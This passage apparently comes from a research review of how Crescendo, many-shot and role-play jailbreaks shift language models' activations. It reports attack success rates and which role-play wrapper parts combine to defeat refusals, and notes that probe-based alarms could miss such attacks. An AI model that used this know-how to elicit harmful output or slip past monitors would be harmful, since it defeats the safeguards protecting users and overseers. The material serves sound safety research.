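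They compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a version that Zou and colleagues had hardened in 2024 using a method called circuit breakers. This method fine-tunes a model so that harmful text produces activations unlike those it produced before. If h is the original model's activation for a harmful passage and h′ is the activation of the model in training for the same passage, the training minimizes

max(0, cosine similarity of h and h′)

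This loss reaches zero when the two activations are at right angles. If the original activation were (3, 4), training might turn it to (4, −3). A separate loss keeps activations on ordinary text close to their original values. When the hardened model starts to produce something harmful, its later layers receive activations that no longer support a sensible continuation, and the output breaks down. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw this when the model responded to one direct harmful request with a long string of repeated fragments. In their other examples of direct requests, the model refused normally.

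Zou and colleagues reported that circuit breakers cut the average success rate of various unseen single-turn attacks to 3.8%. Crescendo, a multi-turn attack, succeeded far more often when Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it. They automated it with PyRIT, an open tool for testing AI systems, and made 20 attempts at each of ten harmful goals, with up to ten turns per attempt. The attack success rate, as labelled by a language-model judge, was 64.2% against the original model and 54.2% against the one with circuit breakers.

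These percentages are rough. Several of the rates for single goals aren't multiples of 5%, so fewer than 20 attempts must have counted for them. The effect of circuit breakers also varied a lot between goals. They cut the rate for one weapons request from 55.6% to 7.1%, while the rate for another rose from 52.9% to 62.5%. Because the judge's verdicts didn't always match the researchers' definition of success, the researchers carried out five attacks by hand against the hardened model and based the rest of the study on those.

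For each of the five conversations, the researchers ran the harmful final answer through both models, first with only the last user message before it, then with the last two turns, and so on back to the start of the conversation. They recorded the activations on the answer's tokens each time. Because the answer stays the same, any change in a model's activations on it must come from the history.

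They read these activations with a probe, a small neural network that they trained on 2,400 harmful and 2,400 benign single-turn exchanges to classify individual response tokens. Its accuracy on held-out tokens was 99.7% for the original model and 99.9% for the hardened one. These figures probably overstate its accuracy, because the researchers split the data by token, so tokens from the same response could end up in both the training and test sets.

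In both models, the probe tended to classify a smaller share of the harmful answer's tokens as harmful as the researchers added conversation history. Most of the drop usually came between one turn and two. A firearms conversation was the exception, possibly because the probe's training data contained little like it. With the full conversation included, the activations were closer to the benign examples than to the harmful ones.

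Three variations show which parts of the history matter:

- The researchers merged the whole conversation into a single user message. The probe's readings hardly changed, and the attack still worked in four of the five cases. The models therefore don't seem to treat their own earlier answers differently from the same words in a user's message.
- They masked the model's earlier answers, so that the final answer couldn't draw on them. The share of tokens classed as harmful rose clearly in some conversations and barely in others. Where it barely rose, the user's messages were probably doing most of the work.
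- They replaced the history with a blunt statement of the harmful goal. The share rose considerably every time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that because no single Crescendo message is explicitly harmful, the model stays in a "benign" region of activation space from turn to turn. By the end, it has all the context it needs to write the harmful answer and still represents that answer as benign.

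Under this explanation of Crescendo, the model could remain a helpful assistant throughout and fail to recognize the harm, whereas in persona drift it leaves its usual character. Many Crescendo messages are explanatory or how-to questions, the kind that kept the models near the assistant end of the Assistant Axis in Lu and colleagues' conversations. A successful Crescendo attack might therefore leave the projection on that axis high. Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't measure the axis, but if the projection does stay high, an alarm based on it would miss such attacks.

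The experiment also can't show when during the conversation the model's activations began to change, because it takes readings from only one final answer and counts turns back from the end. It has no harmless history of the same length for comparison. The final message of a Crescendo conversation often refers back to earlier ones and makes little sense alone. Any text added to restore the missing context might have shifted the readings.

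All five conversations were also successful attacks. Without failed attacks to compare them with, one can't tell whether a benign reading makes an attack succeed or whether any gradual conversation on the subject produces a benign reading.

The PCA plots add little to the probe results. In the original model, the first two components explain only 6.7% of the variance, and even the single-turn harmful and benign examples barely separate. In the hardened model they separate clearly, and the Crescendo answer moves from the harmful cluster to the benign one as history grows. But circuit-breaker training deliberately pushed harmful and benign text apart, so the clearer separation is partly a result of it.

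The researchers say the probe may be detecting some difference between single-turn and Crescendo text other than harmfulness. For example, its harmful training examples came from direct exchanges, so it may have learned to detect an openly harmful request earlier in the text. Its readings would then fall in a Crescendo conversation whether or not the model represented the answer itself as harmful.

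### Readings that reverse

A probe or direction can also stop tracking the concept it tracked at the start of a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind, mainly on Gemma 3 27B, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*.

The researchers wrote sets of yes/no questions in which "yes" and "no" were correct equally often. Some questions were general, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and others were about the subject of a particular conversation. At different points in the conversation, they appended a question, filled in one of the two answers for the model, and recorded the activation while the model read "Yes" or "No". To find a factuality direction, they trained a logistic regression, a simple linear probe, to separate true from false answers to the general questions.

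They summarized each set with a margin. If φ is the probe's score for an answer, the margin is the sum over all questions of

φ(true answer) − φ(false answer)

If the true answer to a question scores 2 and the false one scores −1, the question contributes 3 to the margin. If a conversation changes those scores to −1 and 1, the question contributes −2, because the probe now scores the false answer higher than the true one.

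A simple prompt was enough to reverse a model's factuality scores. A user told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give the opposite of every real answer, and two example exchanges followed. By the end, false answers to held-out science questions scored as more factual than true ones. Scores on an ethics direction built in the same way also reversed.

The factuality direction may have tracked the answer the model was supposed to give rather than the true one. These are normally the same because post-training rewards correct answers. The researchers therefore added opposite-day versions of the general questions to the probe's training data, so that the regression had to find a direction that stayed correct under that instruction. They used this more robust direction in the main experiments.

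It still reversed. The researchers replayed two conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. One was a published discussion about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model moves from describing the spiritual power of chakras to describing itself as a god. In both, the margin for general questions stayed roughly the same, while the margin for questions on the conversation's own subject turned negative. Gemma's answers changed in much the same way:

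| Questions that Gemma 3 27B answered correctly | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The readings changed in a similar way when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself instead of replaying it, keeping the user's side as close to the original as possible. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 showed the same pattern more weakly, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. Qwen3 14B also showed the opposite-day reversal, but the researchers couldn't test it on the longer conversations because it answered the consciousness questions at roughly chance level even without a preceding conversation.

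Lampinen and colleagues think the model is adopting a role, not changing what it knows. They replayed a scripted argument in which two copies of a language model took opposite sides on whether they were conscious. After a few turns, the readings swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. At the end of the chakra conversation, they added one exchange in which the user asked for a review and the model criticized its own answers. The margin then moved most of the way back towards the true answers but stayed below zero.

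Stories moved the readings much less than the conversations did. A science-fiction story about a civilization inside the sun hardly moved them, and a story about a conscious language model with the same name as the tested one moved them somewhat more. Danilov and colleagues likewise found that a model writing a story differs internally from one playing a character.

If the role-play explanation is right, the factuality direction may consistently represent what the current speaker would call true. Its reversal would then accurately reflect a change in the speaker's position. But it would not work as a lie detector, because it would classify a false answer that fits the role as true.

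The effect of steering can also reverse. The researchers found another direction, at the token just before the answer, that made Gemma more likely to say "yes" when they steered along it with no prior conversation. After the chakra conversation, the same steering made "no" more likely. After the consciousness conversation, it still made "yes" more likely.

The study covers only a few conversations and concepts, and its two main conversations are extreme. The probe reads answers that are already written, so it doesn't show that the factuality direction causes the model's answers. Asking the question might also change the model's role.

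### Fixed directions in a changing conversation

Lampinen and colleagues didn't test the refusal direction or the Assistant Axis, and the readings for their general questions stayed roughly the same, so there is no reason to assume that every direction reverses. But given their result, a projection of 4 on a direction derived from single exchanges may not mean the same thing at the fifteenth turn as at the first.

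Bullwinkel and colleagues' probe is the most exposed to this problem because they trained it on single-turn data and applied it to multi-turn conversations. A result from another task suggests the concern is real. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) cites a study in which Obeso and colleagues found that truthfulness probes trained on long texts also worked on short answers, but those trained on short answers failed on long texts.

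The Assistant Axis might be a safer measure. If factuality readings reverse because the model has changed roles, a direction that measures the role itself could keep its meaning while the others change. Lu and colleagues' conversations give this some support, since the replies at low projections were often visibly odd. But they picked those examples for illustration, and the axis comes from answers given without any earlier conversation.

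Researchers could check this by putting the same ten turns of conversation before both the default assistant's answers and the role-played ones, recomputing the axis, and measuring its cosine similarity with the original. A similarity as low as those Yoo and colleagues found between some languages would mean that the trajectories partly reflect a change in the axis itself.

The choice of layer is a smaller worry. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), truth probes in early layers mostly pick up whether a sentence is affirmative or negative, and a reading from a single layer can mislead. Lampinen and colleagues found the reversal at nearly every layer where they could read factuality reliably, so their result doesn't depend on a single layer, but Lu and colleagues plotted their trajectories at only one middle layer.

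## Measurements taken as harmful examples fill the prompt

In a long conversation, the topic, the user's tone and the length all change together. Many-shot prompts are easier to study because an experimenter can keep the final request fixed and change only the number of harmful examples before it.

### The power law and later training

Many-shot jailbreaking, which Anil and colleagues described in 2024, fills a prompt with harmful questions that an invented assistant answers willingly. These examples can get a model to answer the next harmful question, and the method worked on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Meta. It relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. For example, a model given pairs of English and French words will translate the next English word.

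Anil and colleagues measured how likely a model was to give a particular harmful answer, using the negative log-likelihood (NLL). This is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the answer, so a lower NLL means a more likely answer. With n examples in the prompt, they found approximately

NLL = C × n^(−α)

where C is the NLL after one example and α sets how quickly it falls. This is a power law, and it gives a straight line with slope −α when NLL and n are both on logarithmic scales. Suppose C is 10 and α is 0.5. After one example the harmful answer has a probability of about 1 in 22,000. After four examples the NLL is 5 and the probability about 1 in 150, and after sixteen it is 2.5 and about 1 in 12. There is no threshold in the formula, so a refusal that holds after ten examples may fail after a hundred.

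If safety training doubles C in this case, an attacker can cancel the gain with four times as many examples, but if it brings α to zero, adding examples has no effect. Earlier work had suggested that fine-tuning raises C and leaves α unchanged. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, reproduced the power law on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that fine-tuning could also lower α.

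The researchers trained the model on about 4,000 prompts. Some were many-shot attacks that ended in a proper refusal, and others were ordinary conversations included to keep the model useful. They also simulated a host that strips the standard role markers from a user's text, which forces the attacker to invent labels for the two speakers. Against attacks with invented labels, fine-tuning changed the slope from −0.022 to −0.013 on one set of harmful questions. On two other harmful sets, and on a set where the assistant insults the user, the slope went from slightly negative to slightly positive, so more examples no longer helped the attacker. With up to 48 examples, the fine-tuned model gave almost no inappropriate answers, while the original model often gave them.

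Their prompts had to fit into 8,192 tokens. On the first set of questions, where the slope stayed negative, they projected that the fine-tuned model would begin to fail at around 256 examples. An attacker could include that many, since Chen and colleagues later did so in prompts to the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The effect of harmful examples varies a good deal across other models. Chen and colleagues put 32 harmful examples before requests from the HarmBench benchmark and had Llama Guard 3, Meta's moderation model, judge the answers. The attack success rate was 63.5% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compared with 10.2% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 10.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) tested OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B with up to 128 examples, and its compliance with harmful requests stayed low.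 Google's Gemma 4 31B, though newer, complied with 22.4% of the same requests with no examples and 68.3% with 64 examples, the last 48 of which were harmful.

### One request after 1 to 16 harmful examples

Chen and colleagues measured how harmful examples in the prompt affect activations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They took a harmful request that the model refuses when it stands alone, placed 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful exchanges before it, and recorded the activation at the prompt's final token.

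They plotted these many-shot activations on the two axes they had fitted with PCA to isolated harmful and benign prompts. Those axes mostly capture how a model separates harmful requests from benign ones when each is given alone, so the plot shows which group the request resembles when it follows the examples.

In both models, the activations clustered with the harmful prompts after one example. The center of the cluster moved closer to the benign prompts with each increase in the number of examples, and after 16 the whole cluster lay on the benign side. The shift therefore has a specific direction, from harmful to benign, as the claim about context requires.

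Chen and colleagues go further and describe the attack as "accumulative vector addition", in which every example adds a small and consistent displacement. Their derivation, which treats the examples as a kind of fine-tuning, builds on this description. The order of the clusters alone doesn't establish that the displacement is consistent. The number of examples doubles at each step, so if each one added the same displacement, the gap between the clusters for 8 and 16 examples would be eight times the gap between those for 1 and 2. Evenly spaced clusters would mean that later examples add less, which is closer to the power law's diminishing returns. The paper doesn't report the distances needed to tell which is the case.

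The activation measurements are also only loosely linked to refusals. They stop at 16 examples, and the attack success rates begin at 32. The paper's main results give Qwen a 39.5% success rate on HarmBench at 32 examples, but a later passage gives 22.0% at 32 examples and 39.5% only at 256. Either way, Qwen gave no harmful answer to most requests after 32 examples, although its activations for the plotted request had already crossed to the benign side after 16. That request may have been easy to attack, but being on the benign side of this plane seems unlikely to be enough to make the model comply.

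The plot leaves out thousands of dimensions, and the PCA used only prompts without context, so the plane doesn't represent whatever is specific to long prompts. Chen and colleagues don't say which layer the activations came from or how much of the variance the plane explains. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' similar plot, that share was small.

The study does not control for prompt length or compare harmful examples with harmless ones. A request after 16 exchanges comes much later in the text than a request after one, and it follows many more answers in which the assistant complies. The same number of harmless exchanges might move the activation just as far.

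The examples also share a format, since Chen and colleagues checked that each harmful question opened with the same three words and that each answer was a bulleted list. This makes the examples comparable but gives the model a second pattern to pick up. At the final token, the model is predicting the first word of its answer, so part of the movement in its activations could come from predicting another bulleted list.

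Both models are small and vulnerable to many-shot attacks. Repeating the measurement on a model that resists such attacks, such as GPT-OSS-20B, would be useful. If its activations also crossed to the benign side while it kept refusing, the crossing would not explain why refusals fail.

It is unclear whether this movement is a shift away from the assistant persona, because the plane separates harmful requests from benign ones and was not built to separate the assistant from other characters. If the request comes to resemble a benign one, the model may answer it as the ordinary helpful assistant, as Bullwinkel and colleagues propose for Crescendo. Ackerman and Panickssery instead say the model responds as if it were the invented assistant in the examples. Projecting the same activations onto the Assistant Axis would help distinguish these accounts.

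### Harmless examples, order and format

Dai and Patel, of the bank Capital One, ran the missing control but measured only behavior, not activations. They built prompts from two kinds of exchange, one in which the assistant helped with a harmful request and one in which it helped with a harmless request. If a model learns only that the assistant does what users ask, both kinds should weaken refusals equally.

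They tested four open models on 1,404 harmful requests, each with two random selections of examples. They counted an answer as compliance if WildGuard did not label it a refusal, a looser standard than requiring Llama Guard to judge the answer harmful. With the total number of examples fixed, compliance generally rose with the share of harmful examples in Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo 3.1 32B and Gemma 4 31B, so harmful and harmless examples are not interchangeable for these models. Neither kind had much effect on GPT-OSS-20B.

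To see what harmless examples add, Dai and Patel kept 8, 16 or 32 harmful examples next to the final request and put a growing number of harmless ones before them. They then fitted the equation

log-odds of compliance = β₀ + β₁ log(H + 1) + β₂ log(B + 1)

where H is the number of harmful examples and B the number of harmless ones. A negative β₂ means that harmless examples strengthen refusals. The last column below applies the equation to 31 added examples, assuming natural logarithms.

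| Model | Compliance with no examples | β₂ | Odds of compliance after adding 31 harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | −0.178 | multiplied by 0.54 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.4% | −0.201 | multiplied by 0.50 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 15.7% | −0.012 (not significant) | multiplied by 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.032 | multiplied by 1.12 |

Compliance fell in Llama and Gemma as harmless examples made the prompt longer, so length alone does not weaken refusals in these two models. This matters for the activation measurement because Chen and colleagues' plot includes Llama-3.1-8B. If harmless examples also moved that model's activations to the benign side, the movement could hardly be the cause of its compliance.

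Dai and Patel repeated the test with harmless requests that matched the harmful ones in sentence structure and approximate length. For example, instructions for building a bomb became instructions for building a PC. The trends were the same in the three susceptible models, so the difference depends on whether the assistant in the example goes along with something harmful, not on the topic or style of the harmless examples.

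The number of harmful examples doesn't determine the outcome either. When 16 of 64 examples were harmful, Llama complied 10.5 percentage points less often than with no examples. When 32 were harmful it complied 7 points more often, and when 48 were harmful it complied 17 points more often. Sixteen harmful examples alone moved Llama's activations across the plane, but nobody has measured where the activations go when 48 harmless examples are added.

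When a prompt contained equal numbers of both kinds of examples, compliance in all three susceptible models was highest if the harmful ones came last. Moving the harmful examples from the start to the end of a 64-example prompt raised compliance by about 35 points for Gemma, 19 for Llama and 13 for OLMo. Compliance differed little between placing them at the start and placing them in the middle, so what comes just before the request seems to matter most. Similarly, Lu and colleagues found that the latest message in a conversation predicted a reply's position on the Assistant Axis.

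Dai and Patel used OLMo's published checkpoints to compare training stages. After supervised fine-tuning, harmless examples made the model more willing to answer harmful requests (β₂ = +0.092), so general cooperativeness and compliance with harmful requests were linked at that stage. The effect disappeared after preference training and did not return after reinforcement learning. Dai and Patel leave open whether preference training also separated the two inside the model.

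Dai and Patel began every example answer with the same short phrase and counted how often the model copied it. When the phrase was a neutral "Answer:", Llama copied it in 86.9% of its refusals. Gemma almost never copied a phrase when it refused. In Llama, at least, examples can therefore change how an answer starts without changing whether it is a refusal. Chen and colleagues' examples also share a format, so an activation at the last token of the prompt could reflect either how the answer will start or whether it will be a refusal.

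### Text to continue or text to consult

A prompt can contain harmful text without inviting the model to produce more of it. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such an invitation matters. It measured emergent misalignment, in which examples of bad advice on one narrow subject make a model give harmful or reckless answers to unrelated questions. It did not measure compliance with harmful requests.

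In one experiment, researchers put eight pieces of risky financial advice, or eight pieces of reckless advice about extreme sports, in the prompt as either examples or documents. The examples were blocks of prompts and responses, with an empty response for the model to fill in. The documents were excerpts for the model to consult. Across ten sets of examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers to 30.6% of questions after the financial examples and 0.6% after the same advice in documents. For sports, the figures were 32.3% and 0.8%.

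Both logs of earlier assistant answers and documents could produce the effect when the prompt told the model to continue in the same style. With the same financial advice in both formats, this instruction raised the rate from 3.9% to 52.3% for logs and from 0% to 68.0% for documents. With the instruction and harmless advice of nearly the same length, the rate was 0%. The model seems to need both harmful content and a reason to treat it as behavior to continue.

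They also varied the apparent source of the harmful advice, which was either the assistant's own earlier turns in the conversation or the output of a tool the assistant had called. Each figure below is the share of 105 answers that were misaligned.

| Model and subject, from Liu and colleagues | Assistant's words | Assistant's words, told to continue | Tool output | Tool output, told to continue |
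|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, finance | 4.8% | 52.4% | 0.0% | 44.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, sports | 1.0% | 45.7% | 1.0% | 45.7% |
| Grok 4.1, finance | 0.0% | 35.2% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Grok 4.1, sports | 0.0% | 19.0% | 0.0% | 1.9% |

Gemini followed the instruction wherever the text came from. Grok, from xAI, followed it when the text appeared as its own words but mostly ignored it when the text appeared as tool output. Most of the effect in both models came from the instruction to continue, since harmful text in the assistant's own turns had almost no effect without it. The percentages are probably too low, because a human rater who reviewed a sample judged all 11 Gemini answers that followed the instruction to be misaligned, while the automatic judge, Claude Opus 4.8, had flagged only two.

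Most other models didn't show the effect. With eight financial examples and no instruction to continue, the rates were 10.9% for Grok 4.1, 1.6% for Kimi K2.5, and 0% for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5. Older open models from Qwen and Mistral showed no consistent difference between examples and documents, even with 128 examples.

More examples didn't strengthen the effect in Gemini, either. The share of misaligned answers after financial examples stayed near 40% with two, four and eight examples, then fell to 27.4% with 16 and 7.8% with 64, partly because the model refused more often. This sweep used one set of examples, so the decline might come from the particular advice or from the prompt's length. The result is a reason not to assume that the many-shot power law holds for other kinds of harm.

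Liu and colleagues did read activations, but only in GPT-OSS-20B. At layer 12 of 24, they fitted a direction to the extra change that the instruction to continue produced with harmful text, compared with harmless text:

(harmful, continue − harmful, neutral) − (harmless, continue − harmless, neutral)

On financial prompts they hadn't used for the fit, this quantity was 24.7 along the direction, larger than along any of 100 random directions. They then steered the activations to test for a causal effect. Pushing activations against the direction lowered misaligned answers from 20.3% to between 12.5% and 18.8%, with no steady trend, and steering with control directions had about the same effect. Pushing along the direction did not cause misalignment. They therefore claim only a correlation.

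Even the correlation is hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the prompts that combine harmful text with the instruction to continue, but their average projection for harmful text barely changes with the instruction, from 235.8 to 232.4. If those averages come from the same financial test, the projection for harmless text must have fallen by about 28 to produce a difference of 24.7. The direction would then mostly reflect what happens when a model continues harmless advice.

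The behavioral result suggests another control for the many-shot measurement. Researchers could give Llama the same 16 harmful exchanges as a document to classify and ask it to identify the harmful request at the end. If the activation still moved to the benign side, exposure to the text would be enough to cause the shift. Otherwise, the shift would depend on Llama treating the exchanges as a conversation to continue.

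### A hundred harmful answers before a reasoning model

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) studies changes in model behavior, which he calls "drift", mostly after fine-tuning. In one test, he instead put 100 earlier medical exchanges in the prompt of an unmodified Qwen3.5-9B, a model that reasons before it answers. The answers in these exchanges appeared as the model's own, and 0%, 75%, 90% or 100% of them were subtly harmful.

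The harmful examples in the prompt had almost no measurable effect on the model's own answers. One set of questions tested whether it would turn down options that expanded its own resources or autonomy. It gave the desired answer 0.9 percentage points more often after 100 harmful exchanges than after 100 correct ones, and Kaplan could rule out a change larger than about 2.5 points in either direction. It gave no harmful answers to the 194 new medical questions it answered. The test was much less sensitive to compliance with openly harmful requests, where it could reliably detect only changes of 11 points or more.

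The model did fail to answer more often, running out of tokens while reasoning on 46 of 240 medical questions and 55 of 790 other questions. After correct examples, it finished every time. These missing answers leave a gap in the result, since the examples could have had the most influence on those questions.

After 100 harmful examples, the model also mentioned in its reasoning on 75% of questions that it might be in a test, compared with 39% after 100 correct examples and 11 to 15% with no examples. It may have noticed that something was wrong with its supposed earlier answers. Kaplan placed the correct answers last in the mixtures with 75% and 90% harmful answers, which probably weakened any effect there, given Dai and Patel's results on order. The order can't explain the result at 100%, where there were no correct answers.

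The examples were subtly bad advice, which gives a model less reason to think that the assistant in the conversation answers openly harmful requests. Reasoning may also have hidden an effect. Kaplan fine-tuned the same model on medical advice that was 75% harmful and compared it with a model fine-tuned on correct advice. Its share of desired answers on the resource questions was 1.2 points lower when it could reason first and 30.4 points lower with reasoning switched off. He reports the test with examples in the prompt only with reasoning on, so the examples could have had a larger effect on the model's direct answers.

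Kaplan also measured the fine-tuned models' activations along trait directions, and these had moved substantially even where the answers with reasoning had not. He gives no such measurements for the unmodified model with 100 examples in its prompt. Its activations may have moved, as they did in Chen and colleagues' work, even though its answers stayed the same, or they may not have moved at all.

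## Controlled comparisons of role-play prompts

A researcher can test the parts of a role-play prompt separately by keeping the harmful request fixed and adding or removing the persona, the story and the instructions around it. Adding harmful examples in batches shows how an attack strengthens, but its parts are harder to separate because every example contains the same ones.

Lu and colleagues measured how much persona prompts increase harmful answers. They took 1,100 pairs of a system prompt and a question from a dataset by Shah and colleagues, which covers 44 categories of harm and assigns the model personas likely to comply. A judge model, DeepSeek-V3, labelled 65.3% to 88.5% of the answers harmful, depending on which of the three mapped models wrote them. Without a persona, it labelled 0.5% to 4.5% of the answers to the same questions harmful.

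The judge agreed with a human rater on 91.6% of 200 samples, so the small baseline rates are rough, but judging errors can't explain a gap this wide. The figures count harmful answers, which aren't always failed refusals. For example, one question asks how to disrupt businesses that damage the environment, and a model can answer it harmlessly by suggesting boycotts. On some questions, the persona may therefore change what the model recommends rather than whether it answers.

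In the conversation mentioned earlier, where Qwen 3 32B played a broker of illegal financial information, the model's projection on the Assistant Axis fell when the user asked about the broker's background, which Qwen had to invent. It rose when the user asked for explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research. After these requests had brought the projection back into the assistant's range, Qwen refused a request about a fake passport in half of the reruns.

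The role-play instruction was still in the prompt at that point, so the ordinary questions must have weakened its effect. But Qwen still complied in the other half of the reruns, so a projection in the normal range did not guarantee a refusal. This was also only one conversation, and the passport question was on a new subject, so Qwen might have refused it half the time even right after the jailbreak.

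### Matched requests in four wrappers

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, ran a much more controlled comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B. For each of 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench, they wrote a benign counterpart by hand, with the same topic, grammatical form and requested output but no harmful goal. The difference between a model's activations on the two requests should mostly reflect harm rather than subject or phrasing.

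They put both versions into four role-play wrappers, which present the request as part of an academic threat analysis, a military briefing, a security exercise or a historical case study. Without a wrapper, the models refused 41.0% to 99.4% of the harmful requests, depending on the model and benchmark. With a wrapper, they refused 0% to 10.4% on average.

For three of the four models, the plain prompts came with a system message describing the model as a helpful assistant and the wrapped prompts had none, so both the wrapper and the system message changed. Gemma doesn't accept system messages, so only the wrapper changed, and its refusals on AdvBench fell from 52.7% to 4.2%.

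The 52.7% refusal rate is probably too low. For these rates, a program counted refusals in three of the models by matching phrases. In separate runs on 257 AdvBench requests, a language-model judge found that Gemma refused 98.8% of the plain requests. This matters for the activation measurements because they include only requests that the phrase matching counted as refused when plain.

### Persona, scenario and suffix

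Chowdhury and colleagues then divided each wrapper into three parts. The persona says who should answer and in what role, the scenario places the request in a situation, and the suffix gives the task, the rules and the output instructions. Each part can be present or absent, which gives eight combinations. The researchers kept the request, the wording of the remaining parts and the system-message policy the same throughout.

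The table averages the results for Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 over both benchmarks and all four wrappers. The rows don't add up to 100% because some answers were neither refusals nor harmful.

| Parts of the wrapper present | Harmful answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Suffix | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
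| Persona and suffix | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and suffix | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

If the effects of the individual parts added up, the full wrapper would draw harmful answers about 36% of the time, less than half the measured rate. A part that has little effect alone can have a large effect when combined with others. With Qwen3 included, adding the scenario to a prompt that already had the suffix raised the rate of harmful answers by 38.4 percentage points, and adding the suffix to a prompt that already had the scenario raised it by 53.7 points.

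These two results are fairly robust. The judge marked 9,302 of the 58,496 answers as uncertain, but both effects stay positive even if every uncertain or unclassified answer is counted against them. The 12.4-point effect of adding a persona to the other two parts does not stay positive under the same assumption.

The persona alone lowered refusals by less than five points, which fits poorly with the idea that role-play works mainly by moving the model out of its assistant character. However, these wrappers cast the model as a threat analyst, a colonel, a security tester and a historical analyst, and Lu and colleagues found analysts and consultants at the assistant end of their map. By contrast, Shah and colleagues' dataset uses personas such as a violent eco-extremist. Chowdhury and colleagues' wrappers may weaken refusals without moving the model far along the Assistant Axis, though they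 didn't measure this.

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) provides further evidence that persona and refusal can change independently. It studies state-space models and RWKV, which carry earlier text forward in a running state instead of using attention. In one test, wrapping a harmful prompt in role-play shifted the model's activations in a direction that had a cosine similarity of −0.30 with the refusal direction. Suppressing only the persona direction gave an attack success rate of 79.5%, because the model dropped the character without starting to refuse. Amplifying only the refusal direction gave 38.0%, and doing both gave 17.5%. The two directions were aligned in the transformers it tested, so the result may not carry over to attention-based models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen.

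### Two scores for one contrast

To find out what a wrapper does inside a model, Chowdhury and colleagues averaged the activations for harmful requests and subtracted the average for their benign counterparts. They did this for plain prompts, which gives a contrast p, and for wrapped prompts, which gives a contrast w. They then measured how much of p is left in w:

score = (w · p) / (p · p)

A score of 1 means the wrapped contrast is as strong along the plain direction as the plain contrast was, and a score of 0 means it has no component along that direction. The researchers call the score harmfulness retention when they compute it on the request tokens and refusal transfer when they compute it on the assistant-start tokens.

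Suppose p is (4, 3) in both places, so p · p is 25. If w is (2, 4) on the request tokens, harmfulness retention is (8 + 12) / 25 = 0.8. If w is (1, −0.5) on the assistant-start tokens, refusal transfer is (4 − 1.5) / 25 = 0.1. This second score is lower both because the contrast has shrunk from a length of 5 to about 1.1 and because it has turned, with a cosine similarity to p of 0.45.

The measured values are close to those in the example. The researchers computed them separately for requests that the model refused only without the wrapper and for requests that it still refused with the wrapper. The table gives averages on AdvBench over the last quarter of the layers. Qwen3 has no values for the second group because it never refused a wrapped request.

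| Model | Harmfulness retention, refusal reversed | Harmfulness retention, still refused | Refusal transfer, refusal reversed | Refusal transfer, still refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.803 | 0.834 | 0.141 | 0.297 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.802 | 0.739 | 0.114 | 0.263 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.746 | 0.735 | 0.094 | 0.303 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.756 | – | 0.067 | – |

Most of the difference between harmful and benign requests therefore remains at the request, but little remains where the answer begins. Chowdhury and colleagues call this pattern "safety-relay attenuation". The pattern was the same on HarmBench, with somewhat higher scores.

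Harmfulness retention is about the same whether or not the model refuses, so it is a poor predictor of the outcome. Refusal transfer is lower when the wrapper gets the model to comply. But it was only about 0.3 even for requests the models refused, so models can apparently still refuse after most of the contrast is lost.

Some of the groups behind these averages are very small. In the academic wrapper, for example, Llama still refused only four AdvBench requests, and Gemma refused none. The researchers repeated the analysis with one shared reference contrast and left out wrappers with fewer than 5, 10 or 20 refused requests. The gap in refusal transfer remained every time.

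The pattern also appeared outside the main experiments:

- With thinking switched on, Qwen3 gave harmful answers to about 90% of wrapped requests, and the contrast was again weak at the tokens before its reasoning began.
- Llama-3.1-70B resisted better. The security-exercise wrapper raised its harmful answers from 2.5% to 34.2%, but where the wrapper worked, retention was 0.741 and transfer 0.067.
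- Automatically generated role-play prompts succeeded on 46% to 62% of requests in three models, with transfer below 0.1.

Two other factors explain part of the high retention, which makes it weaker evidence that the model still recognizes harm. A token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so a suffix placed after the request can't affect the request's activations. The harmful and benign requests also contain different words, so some contrast between their activations will remain whatever text surrounds them.

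Low transfer has a similar problem, because the scores alone can't show whether the fading contrast causes the compliance or just accompanies it. The assistant-start tokens come just before the answer, so if the model is about to comply with both versions of a request, we would expect its activations for the two to be similar.

### Editing the states where the answer begins

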